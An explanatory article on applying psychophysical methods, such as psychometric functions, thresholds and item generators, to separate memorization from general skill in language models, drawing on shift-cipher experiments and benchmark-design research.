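# Psychophysical methods for separating memorization from general skill in language models

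## What psychophysics measures, and why a benchmark score mixes memory with skill

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that relates physical stimuli to what an observer perceives. An experimenter varies one property of a stimulus in controlled steps, records the observer's responses at each step and draws a curve through the results. Gustav Fechner, a physicist and philosopher, set out the classical methods in 1860. Researchers have since used them to study all the main human senses and, more recently, machines.

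A large language model learns patterns from an enormous body of text and uses them to produce text, including answers to questions. Developers usually grade such a model with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and report the percentage it gets right. The model may get a question right because it can work out answers to questions of that kind, or because its training text contained that very question and its answer. The percentage includes both cases. Psychophysical methods offer a way to separate them. Researchers vary the difficulty of the questions in steps, trace how accuracy falls, and compare results on questions the model saw in training with results on matched questions it did not see.

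### A faint light in a dark room

In 1942 Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne published a classic experiment on how little light a person can see. Their observers first sat in the dark for about 40 minutes, because the eye keeps gaining sensitivity for the first half hour (Sensation & Perception, *How Many Quanta Does It Take?*). They then watched for a flash that lasted a thousandth of a second. The flash was so small and brief that its exact size and duration didn't affect whether people saw it. The experimenters also fixed its colour and the part of the retina it fell on, so only the number of photons varied.

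Observers saw the flash 60% of the time when it contained about 90 photons. Roughly three of those photons bounce off the front of the eye, half of the rest never reach the retina, and the retina's light-sensitive cells, called rods, absorb at most a fifth of what arrives. That leaves about nine photons spread over several hundred rods. Hecht and his colleagues concluded that a single photon is enough to activate a rod, a fact about the eye's internal mechanism that they inferred by counting "yes" answers.

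The experiment found no sharp line between visible and invisible. Observers saw a flash of a given strength on some trials and missed it on others, so any threshold depends on a convention. Manasseh, de Balthasar and colleagues (2013), in *Retinal and post-retinal contributions to the quantum efficiency of the human eye*, call the 60% mark arbitrary. They repeated the experiment with twelve volunteers, presented four intensities in random order, and added about 180 blank trials, in which a warning sound played but no flash followed. Blank trials are needed because people sometimes report a flash that was not there, and someone who says "yes" freely will look more sensitive than someone cautious. The same problem arises with language models. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, argues that common measures of a model's confidence combine its ability to tell its correct answers from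 its incorrect ones with its general tendency to respond confidently.

### The psychometric function

The psychometric function is the curve that gives the probability of a correct response at each level of the stimulus. (In a yes–no task such as the faint flash, it gives the probability of a "yes".) Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, write it in this general form:

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x; α, β)

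Here x is the level on the dimension, the one property that the tester varies. F is an S-shaped function that runs between 0 and 1, such as the logistic or the cumulative normal curve. The four parameters have the following meanings.

| Parameter | What it sets | Faint flash | Language model on a logic puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | Position of the curve along the dimension | How many photons the observer needs | How large a puzzle the model can handle |
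| β | Slope: how fast responses change with level | How quickly "sometimes" turns into "nearly always" | How abruptly accuracy gives way as puzzles grow |
| γ | Guess rate: the floor of the curve | "Yes" when there was no flash | Chance success on multiple choice |
| λ | Lapse rate: the gap between the ceiling and 100% | A blink, a wrong button | A slip of format or copying on an easy puzzle |

Wichmann and Hill treat F as the performance of the mechanism under study. Guessing and lapsing have little scientific interest because neither depends on the stimulus, but a tester who misestimates them will also misestimate α and β. When the observer must choose among n options, γ is usually fixed at 1/n, or 0.25 for four options. A shallow slope is a sign of noisy responses, according to the University of Minnesota's *Psychometric Functions*, so two observers with the same threshold may still differ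 in reliability.

For language models x is usually difficulty, and the curve falls. More photons make a flash easier to see, while more people in a logic puzzle make it harder to solve. A falling logistic does the job:

F(x; α, β) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(x − α))), with β above zero

In an invented example, puzzles have four options, so γ = 0.25, and the other parameters are λ = 0.02, α = 5 people and β = 1.2. The formula gives 96% accuracy for puzzles with two people, about 62% with five, and 27%, barely above chance, with eight.

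Wichmann and Hill place the threshold where F equals one half, which in this example is at five people, although the model still gets about 62% right there. For language models, it is more natural to place it where accuracy itself crosses a stated value, usually 50%, which here happens at about 5.5 people. Either definition is acceptable, but thresholds from multiple-choice and open-answer tests are not equivalent, even at the same stated value, because guessing raises accuracy on multiple-choice tests.

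### Memorization, general skill and contamination

Memorization is a model's success on an item that depends on the item, or a near copy, having been in the training data. General skill is success that carries over to items of the same kind that were not in the training data. Contamination is the presence of test items, or near copies, in the training data. It does not prove memorization, because a model may retain nothing from a question it was trained on and still solve it from scratch.

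These definitions concern what a model gets right and when, and leave open whether it "really" thinks. A textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), instead distinguishes memorization from reasoning by process. It describes memorization as replaying learned patterns when a similar input arrives and reasoning as applying general rules step by step, and says that memorization is often mistaken for reasoning. This distinction is helpful, but a tester cannot see the process, only whether the model still succeeds when the items change. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) notes that researchers often define memorization in this way, as a failure to generalize from familiar problems to systematically modified versions of them.

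How much of a given score comes from memory has to be measured. *On the Reasoning Capacity of AI Models and How to Quantify It* (2025) split the answers of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to a set of hard science questions into reasoning, memorization and guessing. It found mostly mixtures, with memorization persistently present. *MemoReason* (2026), a benchmark built to test how memory affects reasoning over documents, found that direct recall of facts is not the dominant memorization bias in recent models. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that a high score is mostly recall or mostly skill, and the score alone doesn't show the proportions.

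### Two models with the same score

Suppose a model recalls a share r of the items in a benchmark and solves a share q of the rest. Its score is r + (1 − r)q. A score of 70% could come from a model that recalls nothing and solves 70% of the items, one that recalls 70% and solves none of the rest, or one that recalls 40% and solves half of the rest. The score alone therefore cannot determine both r and q, and a longer benchmark of the same sort would only measure the same sum more precisely.

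In this example, the items are spread evenly over five levels of difficulty and require open answers, so guessing rarely succeeds. Model A uses skill and solves fewer items as they get harder. Model B recalls the answers to 70% of the items at every level and can't solve any others. Familiar items appeared in the models' training data, while new items are matched to them but did not appear there.

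| Level | A, familiar items | A, new items | B, familiar items | B, new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 70% | 0% |
| 2 | 95% | 95% | 70% | 0% |
| 3 | 80% | 80% | 70% | 0% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 70% | 0% |
| 5 | 25% | 25% | 70% | 0% |
| Average | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0% |

Both models average 70% on the familiar items. On new items, A's curve stays the same, with its threshold at level 4, while B's score falls to zero.

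B's flat line on the familiar items should make a tester suspicious, because accuracy that comes from skill usually falls as items get harder. But the shape of one curve can't show whether a model is solving items or recalling them. A model C that solves nothing could recall 100, 95, 80, 50 and 25% of the items at the five levels. This might happen if easy puzzles are more common on the web than hard ones. C's curve would be identical to A's, and only new items would reveal that C was relying on memory.

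The difficulty levels become useful when memory and skill mix, which is the realistic case. If A recalls 40% of the familiar items at every level and answers the rest with its usual skill, its accuracy on familiar items becomes 100, 97, 88, 70 and 55%, while its accuracy on new items doesn't change. The gaps between the two curves are 0, 2, 8, 20 and 30 percentage points. A comparison on easy items alone would miss the recall almost entirely.

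If a model recalls a share r of familiar items at every level and otherwise follows ψ, its accuracy on those items is r + (1 − r)ψ(x). This is another psychometric function with the same α and β, a guess rate of r + (1 − r)γ and a lapse rate of (1 − r)λ. Recall that does not depend on difficulty therefore appears as a floor higher than guessing alone would produce. It also moves the 50% point towards harder items, or off the end of the scale as in the example above, even though the underlying skill has not changed. The threshold shift is the distance along the dimension between the thresholds of two such curves.

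### How item response theory differs

Item response theory, which is used in educational testing, produces curves of the same shape. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability that responder m answers item n correctly is σ(θₘ − bₙ), where θ is the responder's ability, b is the item's difficulty and σ is the logistic function. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) gives this formula and mentions richer versions in which items differ in how well they separate strong responders from weak ones. If ability is fixed and difficulty varies, the Rasch formula becomes a falling logistic with α = θ and β = 1, so the mathematics is nearly the same as in psychophysics.

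Item response theory infers difficulty values from the answers, whereas in psychophysics the tester sets them before any model has answered. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) took the first approach. It ran 12 models of varied ability on each benchmark item, up to 32 times per model, and estimated every item's difficulty from the table of success rates. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) defines an item's difficulty as the ability at which a model has an even chance of success. In a psychophysical test, the difficulty level could be the number of people in a puzzle, which stays the same however well the models do.

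Setting difficulty levels in advance is an advantage for studying memorization. If most of the 12 models had memorized a hard question, its estimated difficulty would be low, and the scale would hide the memorization. Memorization can't change a level set in advance. However, the tester has to find a property that actually makes items harder, and most existing benchmarks have no such property to adjust, whereas item response theory works on them as they are.

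Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* describes a method, developed with academic partners, that falls between the two. The team rated tasks from 0 to 5 on each of 18 abilities and plotted the success of 15 models against those ratings. A model's score for each ability is the difficulty at which it had a 50% chance of success. The difficulty values come from the demands of the task, as in psychophysics, but the questions come from existing benchmarks. The team's motive was that benchmark scores give little insight into underlying capabilities and do not reliably predict results on new tasks, according to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which covers the later version published in *Nature*.

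### From image recognition to language models

RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer (2016), in *PsyPhy*, applied the method to image recognition. They wanted to know whether neural networks solve object recognition or only the dataset, a question close to the one about memory and skill. For each of five networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs, they found the picture of each object class that the network recognized most strongly. They then degraded these pictures in 200 steps, with blur, noise or changes of contrast, and plotted accuracy against the amount of damage. They deliberately drew the photographs from the training set, to test each network at its best, so those curves describe only familiar items. They did the same with computer-rendered objects. When a rendered object shrank to a fifth of its size, accuracy on a two-choice matching task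 dropped to about 60% or lower for all five networks, though the object's structure was still clearly visible. They called the plots "item-response curves", an unfortunate name because they chose the levels themselves and inferred no difficulties. *Psychophysical Evaluation of Deep Re-Identification Models* (2020) recounts how later work extended the approach to face recognition and, in DeepMind's Psychlab, to software agents that take the same visual tests as people.

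More recent studies treat language models as the observers, mostly models that accept images as well as text. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) asked models whether they could see a pattern in an image, varied its contrast, and found the 50% point. No model matched human vision in both the shape and the scale of its sensitivity, and rewording the question could change the result considerably. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) found that two models both store numbers internally on a roughly logarithmic scale, but only one could tell quantities apart with human-like precision, at a difference of about 20%. A deterministic model gives the same answer each time it is shown the same image, whereas a person's answers can vary. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large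 Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) therefore made many images at each level, alike in the property under test but different in incidental detail, and used the variation between images as a substitute for the variation in a person's answers. In *A Stevens's Power Law Check-up*, Yang and Chen (2026) tested whether the magnitude estimates of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 grow as a power of the true magnitude, as the psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed for people. The exponent was close to 1 for length, area and angle, but negative for three colour scales, because GPT-5.5 applied its own numerical order to the colours.

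Most of this work studies perception or internal representation. Yang and Chen come closest to addressing memory. They left legends out of their images partly because a model might do well on ordinary charts by recalling familiar chart styles. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) examines how models combine noisy cues, and *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) examines how they rate feelings about gains and losses. The researchers who use such methods to detect memorization largely do not call it psychophysics. They write synthetic puzzles, alter them systematically and infer memorization from the change in accuracy. In psychophysical terms, they are comparing familiar items with new ones, and when the puzzles also come in graded sizes, the results can be plotted as psychometric functions.

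## Choosing what to vary: difficulty must not rise and fall with familiarity

Before plotting a psychometric function for a language model, a tester has to choose which property of the task to vary. Puzzle size is an obvious candidate, but larger puzzles may also have longer prompts, appear less often on the web and have more unusual answers. If accuracy falls as the puzzles grow, any of these differences could be the reason.

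### What a usable dimension needs

A usable dimension has many ordered levels that the tester can set, and changing the level changes how much work a correct answer takes. Everything else that affects accuracy should stay the same across levels, or vary independently of the level so that the tester can account for it.

For language models, three of these other properties need particular care. A longer item gives the model more chances to make a mistake, even if no part of it is harder. The model has also had more practice with kinds of items that are frequent in training text. Finally, the probability of the answer matters because a language model writes by estimating which text is likely to come next. It produces a common phrase more easily than a string of nonsense, even when the task's rules allow only one answer.

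A little algebra shows why a tester can't sort this out afterwards. Let x be the level, f the familiarity of items at that level, and p the probability of a correct response. Suppose that

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − bx + cf

where b is the effect of extra work and c the effect of familiarity. If harder items are steadily rarer, so that f = f₀ − kx, this becomes

log(p / (1 − p)) = (a + cf₀) − (b + ck)x

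The fitted slope is b + ck, and running more trials cannot separate b from ck. The curve would fall even if b were zero, as it did for the invented model C, which solved nothing but had memorized more easy puzzles than hard ones. To separate the effect of work from that of familiarity, a tester needs difficulty levels at which the two do not vary together.

Varying the length of a list in a counting task also varies familiarity, because larger numbers tend to be less common in text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to count the words or characters in lists of 1 to 100. Accuracy followed the frequency of the correct number in web text more closely than its size. For GPT-4 counting words, the rank correlations were 0.84 with frequency and 0.70 with size. The researchers then compared accuracy on numbers at least twice as common as their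 near neighbours with accuracy on the numbers one and two places either side. The models did much better on the common numbers, even though the average size was the same. In one example, GPT-4 counted 30 letters correctly but also answered 30 when there were 29.

Sorting a list in reverse order takes almost the same work as sorting it forward. GPT-4 put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order correctly but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order. The phrase "reverse alphabetical order" is about 150 times rarer on the web than "alphabetical order". With numbers, where the phrases "ascending order" and "descending order" are about equally common, GPT-4 scored 82% for ascending and 80% for descending, so reversal alone does not explain the gap with words.

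### What each account predicts for shift ciphers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 3, *dog* becomes *grj*, and you decode it by moving each letter back 3 places or, because the alphabet wraps around, forward 23. By the shorter route, a shift of n takes min(n, 26 − n) steps per letter. Shifts of 1 and 25 take one step, shifts of 12 and 14 take twelve, and a shift of 13 is the hardest because it takes thirteen.

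A shift of 13 is also by far the most common in web text. People on internet forums use it, under the name rot-13, to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. Shifts of 1 and 3 come next, because they often appear in tutorials and Julius Caesar used a shift of 3. McCoy and colleagues counted mentions of each shift in C4, a large collection of web pages, and found that 13 was about 60 times as common as 2 and over 100 times as common as 12.

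These counts are rough. The researchers searched for phrases such as "Caesar cipher" and "rot-13" and checked the results by hand, discarding false matches such as a gene called ROT2. They also tried searching for coded words directly, but too many of them had other meanings. For example, with a shift of 25, *stop* becomes *rsno*, and RSNO is a Scottish orchestra. The counts also assume that C4 resembles the training data of OpenAI's models, which the company has not published. Still, the difference is a hundredfold, large enough to remain even if the counts are well off.

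Going from a shift of 12 to a shift of 13 therefore adds one step of work per letter and multiplies familiarity by more than 100. The accounts of how a model decodes make different predictions here. The table below uses invented figures for seven-letter words. The error-prone reasoner gets each step wrong 1% of the time, and one wrong step makes the whole word wrong, so its accuracy at a shift of n is 0.99 raised to the power 7 × min(n, 26 − n). The model that relies on recall retrieves 30% of the answers at shifts 1 and 3, 70% at 13 and none elsewhere. The last column combines the two.

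| Shift | Steps per letter | Exact rule-following | Error-prone reasoning | Pure recall | Recall and error-prone reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 93% | 30% | 95% |
| 3 | 3 | 100% | 81% | 30% | 87% |
| 6 | 6 | 100% | 66% | 0% | 66% |
| 12 | 12 | 100% | 43% | 0% | 43% |
| 13 | 13 | 100% | 40% | 70% | 82% |
| 14 | 12 | 100% | 43% | 0% | 43% |
| 20 | 6 | 100% | 66% | 0% | 66% |
| 25 | 1 | 100% | 93% | 0% | 93% |

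Exact rule-following gives the same accuracy at every shift. With error-prone reasoning, accuracy falls to 50% at about ten steps, reaches its lowest point at a shift of 13, and then rises again. If the reasoner could only count backwards, accuracy would keep falling, to 17% at a shift of 25. Pure recall gives isolated peaks, and recall combined with error-prone reasoning gives a valley with a peak in the middle.

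### GPT-4 in 2023

McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from Global Voices, an online news service, and coded them at every shift from 1 to 25. They told each model the shift, gave it one example of a coded sentence and asked for the decoded text without any working. GPT-4 got 82% right at a shift of 1, 2% at 2, 76% at 3 and at least 50% at 13. It stayed below 3% at every other shift. GPT-3.5 got 21% right at 13 and none at any other shift.

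This is close to the recall column. Anyone who can move letters back by one place and by three places can move them back by two, so GPT-4 was not counting through the alphabet. However, GPT-4 did better at shifts of 1 and 3 than at 13, which doesn't fit the recall pattern because 13 is the most common shift. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training data may have had a different mix of documents than C4 does, with more tutorials and fewer forums.

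The coded sentences were probably new to the models. GPT-4 seems to have learned to handle a few particular shifts, and that ability did not carry over to the others. With shift ciphers, then, familiarity depends more on the level than on the individual item, and recall appears as success only at the levels that training text covers well.

The experiment also tested the effect of answer probability, with the shift held at 13. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences but only 13% of sentences made by swapping in unlikely words and shuffling them. Bayes' rule explains why this could happen:

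P(answer | code) ∝ P(code | answer) × P(answer)

For an exact decoder, the first factor on the right is zero for every answer but one, so P(answer) makes no difference. An imperfect decoder is left with several candidates and tends to choose the most ordinary one. To check this, the researchers replaced one word in each sentence with a similar word that was odd in context. When the correct answer described building a bridge "of their owl", GPT-4 wrote "own". Both models produced the likelier sentence more often than the correct one. If a tester used rarer words at harder levels, accuracy would therefore fall even if those levels required no more work.

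### Seven-letter words at all 25 shifts

A model asked only for an answer has little opportunity to reason. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) repeated the test with prompts that asked the model to show its working, and controlled the items more tightly. Every item was a single seven-letter word made up of exactly two tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, so length could not vary with the shift.

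The researchers used GPT-2 to estimate how probable each word was, and sorted the words into five bins. The top bin held words such as *mariner* and *shrines*, and the bottom bin held nonsense such as *xcbrouw*. They coded 100 words from each bin at all 25 shifts, for a total of 12,500 items, and set aside another 50 words per bin to check their statistical model. Because every word appeared at every shift, answer probability could not rise or fall with difficulty.

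They tested GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. When GPT-4 answered without showing its working, it scored zero at most shifts. When the prompt showed it how to decode one letter per line before giving the whole word, its average accuracy rose to 32%. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, jumped at 13, and rose again towards 25. The other two models showed similar trends. A mixture of recall and error-prone reasoning would produce this pattern.

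Answer probability had a large effect as well. At a shift of 13, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 26% on the least probable words to 70% on the most probable. At a shift of 4, it rose from 8% to 53%. A tester using the most probable words would place GPT-4's 50% threshold near a shift of 4, while one using the least probable words would find accuracy far below 50% at that shift.

The researchers also gave GPT-4 the same task in numbers. They replaced letters with their positions in the alphabet, so that decoding became subtraction, wrapping around at zero. GPT-4 was nearly perfect at every shift, and most of its few errors were unfinished answers. It could evidently do the arithmetic but had difficulty working with letters. The size of the shift may also stop measuring difficulty if a model changes its method. A larger shift means more work for a model that steps through the alphabet, but subtracting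 13 is hardly harder than subtracting 2.

### Why the regression supports both recall and noisy reasoning

To test the pattern statistically, Prabhakar and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to GPT-4's answers. This method estimates how each of several properties changes the odds of a correct answer while the others stay constant:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁A + β₂C + β₃F + β₄n + β₅ min(n, 26 − n)

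A is the log probability of the answer, C is the log probability of the coded text, and F is the frequency of the shift in the C4 corpus. The shift n is the number of steps for a model that only moves backwards, and min(n, 26 − n) is the number for a model that takes the shorter route. All of these except C had a statistically significant effect (p < 10⁻¹⁵).

The effects of F and of the step count support different accounts, and the regression can tell them apart because each variable explains a pattern the other can't. The step count can explain why accuracy falls steadily between shifts of 4 and 12 and rises again towards 25. Frequency can't, because all the shifts except 1, 3 and 13 are rare, but it can explain why GPT-4 did better at 13 than at 12 or 14, which the step count can't. If the hardest shift had also been the rarest, the regression would have had little basis for separating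 the two effects.

The p-values show that the effects exist, but with 12,500 answers even a small effect can be significant. The evidence for recall also rests heavily on the shift of 13, because shifts of 1 and 3 are easy as well as common. Part of the peak at 13 may have a cause unrelated to training data. At shifts of 20 to 23, GPT-4 often moved letters the right number of places in the wrong direction. At 13 this mistake is impossible because both directions lead to the same letter.

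Another result is harder to explain this way. When the researchers compared GPT-4's letter-by-letter working with its final answers, they found many cases where the working was wrong but the answer was right.

| Words | Shift | Wrong workings per 100 words | Right answers after wrong working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable | 4 | 74 | 34 |
| Most probable | 13 | 84 | 55 |
| Least probable | 4 | 79 | 1 |
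| Least probable | 13 | 84 | 19 |

With common words, a model can use its knowledge of English to correct errors in its working, such as changing *staz* to *stay*. It can't do that with nonsense words, yet GPT-4 recovered 19 of them at a shift of 13 and only one at a shift of 4. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that at 13 it had also learned in training to go straight from the coded word to the answer, which would be a fairly pure form of recall.

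When the researchers told GPT-4 to think of each letter but write an asterisk in its place, accuracy dropped to about the level it had reached without any working. So the direct route can't account for most of the improvement, and much of it came from the steps that GPT-4 wrote down.

### Newer models and the ceiling

These results describe models from 2023 and 2024. Developers then began training reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested a preview of o1, OpenAI's first such model. Answer probability still made a large difference, with o1 decoding 47% of the least probable texts and 92% of the most probable.

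The advantage of familiar shifts had become harder to detect. On the most probable answers, o1 did about equally well at shifts of 12 and 13, and it did better at 13 only when the answers were less probable. The likely reason is a ceiling effect, since accuracy can't differ much between conditions when a model gets nearly everything right. So the researchers also counted the tokens in o1's working. It used far more at a shift of 12 than at 13, even on a set of items where accuracy was almost the same. Token counts can therefore reveal differences in difficulty that accuracy misses.

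*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) proposed shift ciphers as a test that contamination can't spoil, since anyone can generate unlimited new texts. Musawi and Lu used shifts of 3, 6, 9 and 12, with 25 texts of real words and 25 of nonsense. Of the models they tested fully, only OpenAI's GPT-4o had much success. When allowed to show its working, it decoded 100%, 80% and 68% of the real texts at shifts of 3, 6 and 9. Musawi and Lu attribute the higher score at a shift of 3 to contamination, because that shift is common on the web.

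Their choice of levels makes this hard to establish. A shift of 3 is both the most common of the four and the easiest, and without 13 the design has no level that is both hard and familiar. A model that made occasional slips while counting would show the same decline. The nonsense texts provide better evidence. GPT-4o decoded 28%, 40% and 32% of them, so it did no better at the smallest shift, although with 25 texts per level the difference between 28% and 40% is only three texts. This result fits Musawi and Lu's suggestion that GPT-4o had memorized the coded forms of some real words at a shift of 3.

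They also asked GPT-4o to write a program for the task. Every program ran and gave the right output, even where GPT-4o's direct answers were wrong. A model that can run its own code therefore follows the rule exactly on this task, and its curve is flat at 100%. Testers who want to measure anything else have to prevent the model from using such tools.

Reasoning models soon came close to that line even without special help. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) reused the most probable words from the 2024 study, with 25 words at each of the 25 shifts. When simply asked to reason step by step, GPT-4o got 79.5% right. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, got 98.4% at its highest effort setting. That is ten errors in 625 words, which is too few to show a threshold.

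By autumn 2026, people were using general-purpose models on much harder ciphers. According to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), such models had helped produce dozens of new solutions to historical ciphers. Carter Church, an engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. Nobody supplied the key in these cases, whereas models in the shift-cipher studies were told which shift to undo. Success on historical ciphers doesn't measure how often a model makes errors on nonsense words without tools, but shifts of 1 to 25 on short words may well now be too easy to reach a frontier model's threshold.

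A tester could bring the threshold back into range by using longer messages, as long as the length is the same at every shift. Suppose a model makes one error in 10,000 steps. At a shift of 13, it would decode 99% of seven-letter words without a mistake, but only about 40% of 700-letter messages. The messages would have to be nonsense so that the model couldn't correct its errors by guessing.

### Whose difficulty the scale measures

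Few tasks have steps as easy to count as those of a shift cipher. For mathematics problems, for example, a tester might instead use ratings of how hard people find them, but *LLM Complexity* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about such ratings.

They measured difficulty by how much writing a model needs before it can answer. They let each of five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, produce up to 16,000 tokens of working on a problem. They then cut the working off at various points from 1,000 tokens upwards, and asked for an answer each time. Plotting accuracy against the logarithm of the token budget gives a curve, and the complexity score is

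C = 1 − (area under the curve) / (width of the budget range)

A problem that a model solves within the smallest budget scores 0, and one it can't solve with the largest budget scores 1.

The models' difficulty rankings were largely similar. On twelve kinds of algorithmic problem, such as sorting a list, the average rank correlation between two models was 0.83. On 200 problems from DeepMath, a collection of mathematics questions, each model's average correlation with the others was between 0.46 and 0.55. The models' correlations with DeepMath's own difficulty labels ranged from −0.11 to 0.00.

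Wu and colleagues describe these labels in places as human-annotated, but GPT-4o assigned them, following guidelines for rating competition problems, to approximate how hard people would find each question. The result therefore compares difficulty for the models with GPT-4o's estimate of difficulty for people. Success rates from real students might or might not match the models' results better. Either way, a tester who put those labels on the horizontal axis would have been varying something almost unrelated to how difficult the questions were for the models.

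Problem size also needs checking as a measure of difficulty. One of the tasks asks for the four numbers in a list whose sum comes closest to a target. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, accuracy did not fall steadily as the list grew, probably because a model can try a few plausible candidates and ignore the rest. The growth rate of the best algorithm's running time was also a poor guide to how much the models wrote.

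Memorization can make a hard problem look easy on a scale built from models' own results, just as it can in item response theory. Wu and colleagues chose DeepMath partly because it came out after the models' training data ended, but a new collection can contain old problems. A tester can instead set the difficulty levels from the structure of the task, then run several models on new items to check that accuracy falls from one level to the next.

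## Generating the items and collecting the trials

Each level of the chosen dimension needs many items, and the curve describes skill only if those items were not in the model's training data. Testers therefore usually write a generator, a program that produces unlimited items at a given level with their correct answers. They also have to decide which levels to test and how to count the answers.

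### What a sound generator contains

A generator uses random numbers, which software produces from a starting value called a seed. The same seed always yields the same sequence, so a tester who records the seed for each item can rebuild the item exactly, and other researchers can give it to a different model. A new seed gives a fresh item of the same kind.

The generator also needs a solver, which computes the correct answer. Asking a second language model to grade the answers is a poor substitute. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites a test by Harada and colleagues in which models had to follow ten instructions at once. The judge model marked 65.7% of the answers as following all ten, while a program that checked the instructions marked only 21.3%.

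Next, the generator has to confirm that each item has exactly one solution. Suppose everyone in a logic puzzle either always tells the truth or always lies, and the model has to say who does which. The puzzle has no solution if Ann says "I am a liar", and it has two if Ann and Bob just call each other liars. With N people there are 2ᴺ possible answers, or 1,024 for ten people, so a program can try them all and discard any puzzle without exactly one solution. At least one published test graded models on puzzles with no solution.

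Discarding puzzles can change what the levels measure. If the program rejects 20% of two-person puzzles but 90% of ten-person ones, the ten-person puzzles that remain may be unusual, perhaps with more statements that directly settle someone's identity. A tester should record the rejection rate at every level and compare the puzzles before and after filtering.

Finally, the generator should remove duplicates, which are common at easy levels. If a level has only 400 distinct puzzles, 100 random draws will contain about 12 matching pairs on average. Two puzzles that differ only in people's names are also duplicates, so the generator should put items into a standard form before comparing them. It should also remove any new item that matches a familiar item in the study.

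### Replacing words in meaningless text

Kutomanov designed a task with exactly one correct answer. The model receives a meaningless text and a list of rules such as "lake -> stone". It has to rewrite the text, replacing every "lake" with "stone" and leaving words without a rule unchanged. The items vary mainly in the number of rules.

The words come from a list of 2,220 short English nouns. Each is a single token for the models Kutomanov had in mind, so a model can't get half a replacement right. Three seeds control the rest. One picks the words in the rules, another picks the other words in the text and shuffles them, and the last sets the order of the rules. A tester can change only the last seed to see whether a rule's place in the list matters, apart from the rule's words.

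No word appears in more than one rule, and the replacement words never occur in the original text. So one rule can't trigger another, and a single pass through the text gives the only correct answer. Even a list with one rule has almost five million possible versions, so accidental duplicates are rare. A model may well have learned in training how to follow find-and-replace instructions, but it can't have memorized the answer to a random new text. But Kutomanov published his prompts and the model's answers, so anyone testing later models should use new seeds.

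Every occurrence of a word that needs replacing is a separate yes-or-no trial. One published example has 20 words and two rules that each apply five times, which gives ten trials. A program compares the model's answer with the correct text line by line, with ten words per line, so a skipped word spoils only the rest of its line. The program ignores any opening or closing remark the model adds.

Kutomanov sent 2,958 requests to GPT-4o mini, with texts of 20 to 10,240 words and 1 to 256 rules. The requests produced 642,430 trials in under six hours, at a list price of about six dollars. He estimates the model's "instruction capacity" at 95% correct to be about 37 to 38 rules (with a margin of error of about six) at the start of the answer on a short text where few words need replacing. When every word needs replacing, the capacity drops to about 18 to 19 rules (with a margin of about four).

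Kutomanov calculated these capacities from a statistical model of the log odds of a correct replacement, log(p / (1 − p)), rather than reading them as thresholds from a plot of accuracy against the number of rules. In the model, each rule lowers the log odds by an amount that depends on its place in the list, and longer lists lower them further. His capacity is the number of rules at which the reductions for the whole list add up to the gap between the starting log odds and the log odds for 95% accuracy. However, only the reductions for the list's length and for its own rule's place apply to a single replacement. For the last of 37 rules, his formulas put these at less than 3 units of the nearly 14-unit gap, so they predict far more than 95% accuracy on that replacement.

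Accuracy can also be much lower than the capacities suggest. With eight rules, GPT-4o mini got about half of the replacements right when the text had only eight distinct words, but almost all of them right when it had 64, even though that text was longer. The capacity is therefore better as an index for comparing models than as a number of rules that a user can rely on.

A tester could use the same generator to measure an ordinary threshold by fixing the text at 512 words, replacing one distinct word in eight, and using lists of 8, 16, 32 and 64 rules. Every request would then contain 64 trials. But each word would appear 8, 4, 2 or 1 times, respectively, so the tester would have to check separately whether repetition makes the task easier.

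### Choosing the levels to test

The method of constant stimuli is the simplest approach. The tester fixes the levels in advance and runs many trials at each. In Paire, Hillairet de Boisferon and Paeye (2022), *Empirical validation of QUEST+ in PSE and JND estimations*, volunteers judged whether a disc was smaller or larger than a reference disc. With this method, they saw seven sizes 24 times each and two extreme sizes eight times each. The method traces the whole curve, but many trials fall far from the threshold, where the outcome is nearly certain.

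A staircase chooses each level from the previous answers. In its simplest form, the next item is one step harder after a correct answer and one step easier after an error, so the level stays near the point where accuracy is 50%, which is chance on a two-choice test. Lilljebjörn, Kharrazi and colleagues (2026) criticize an earlier driving study for this reason in *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator*.

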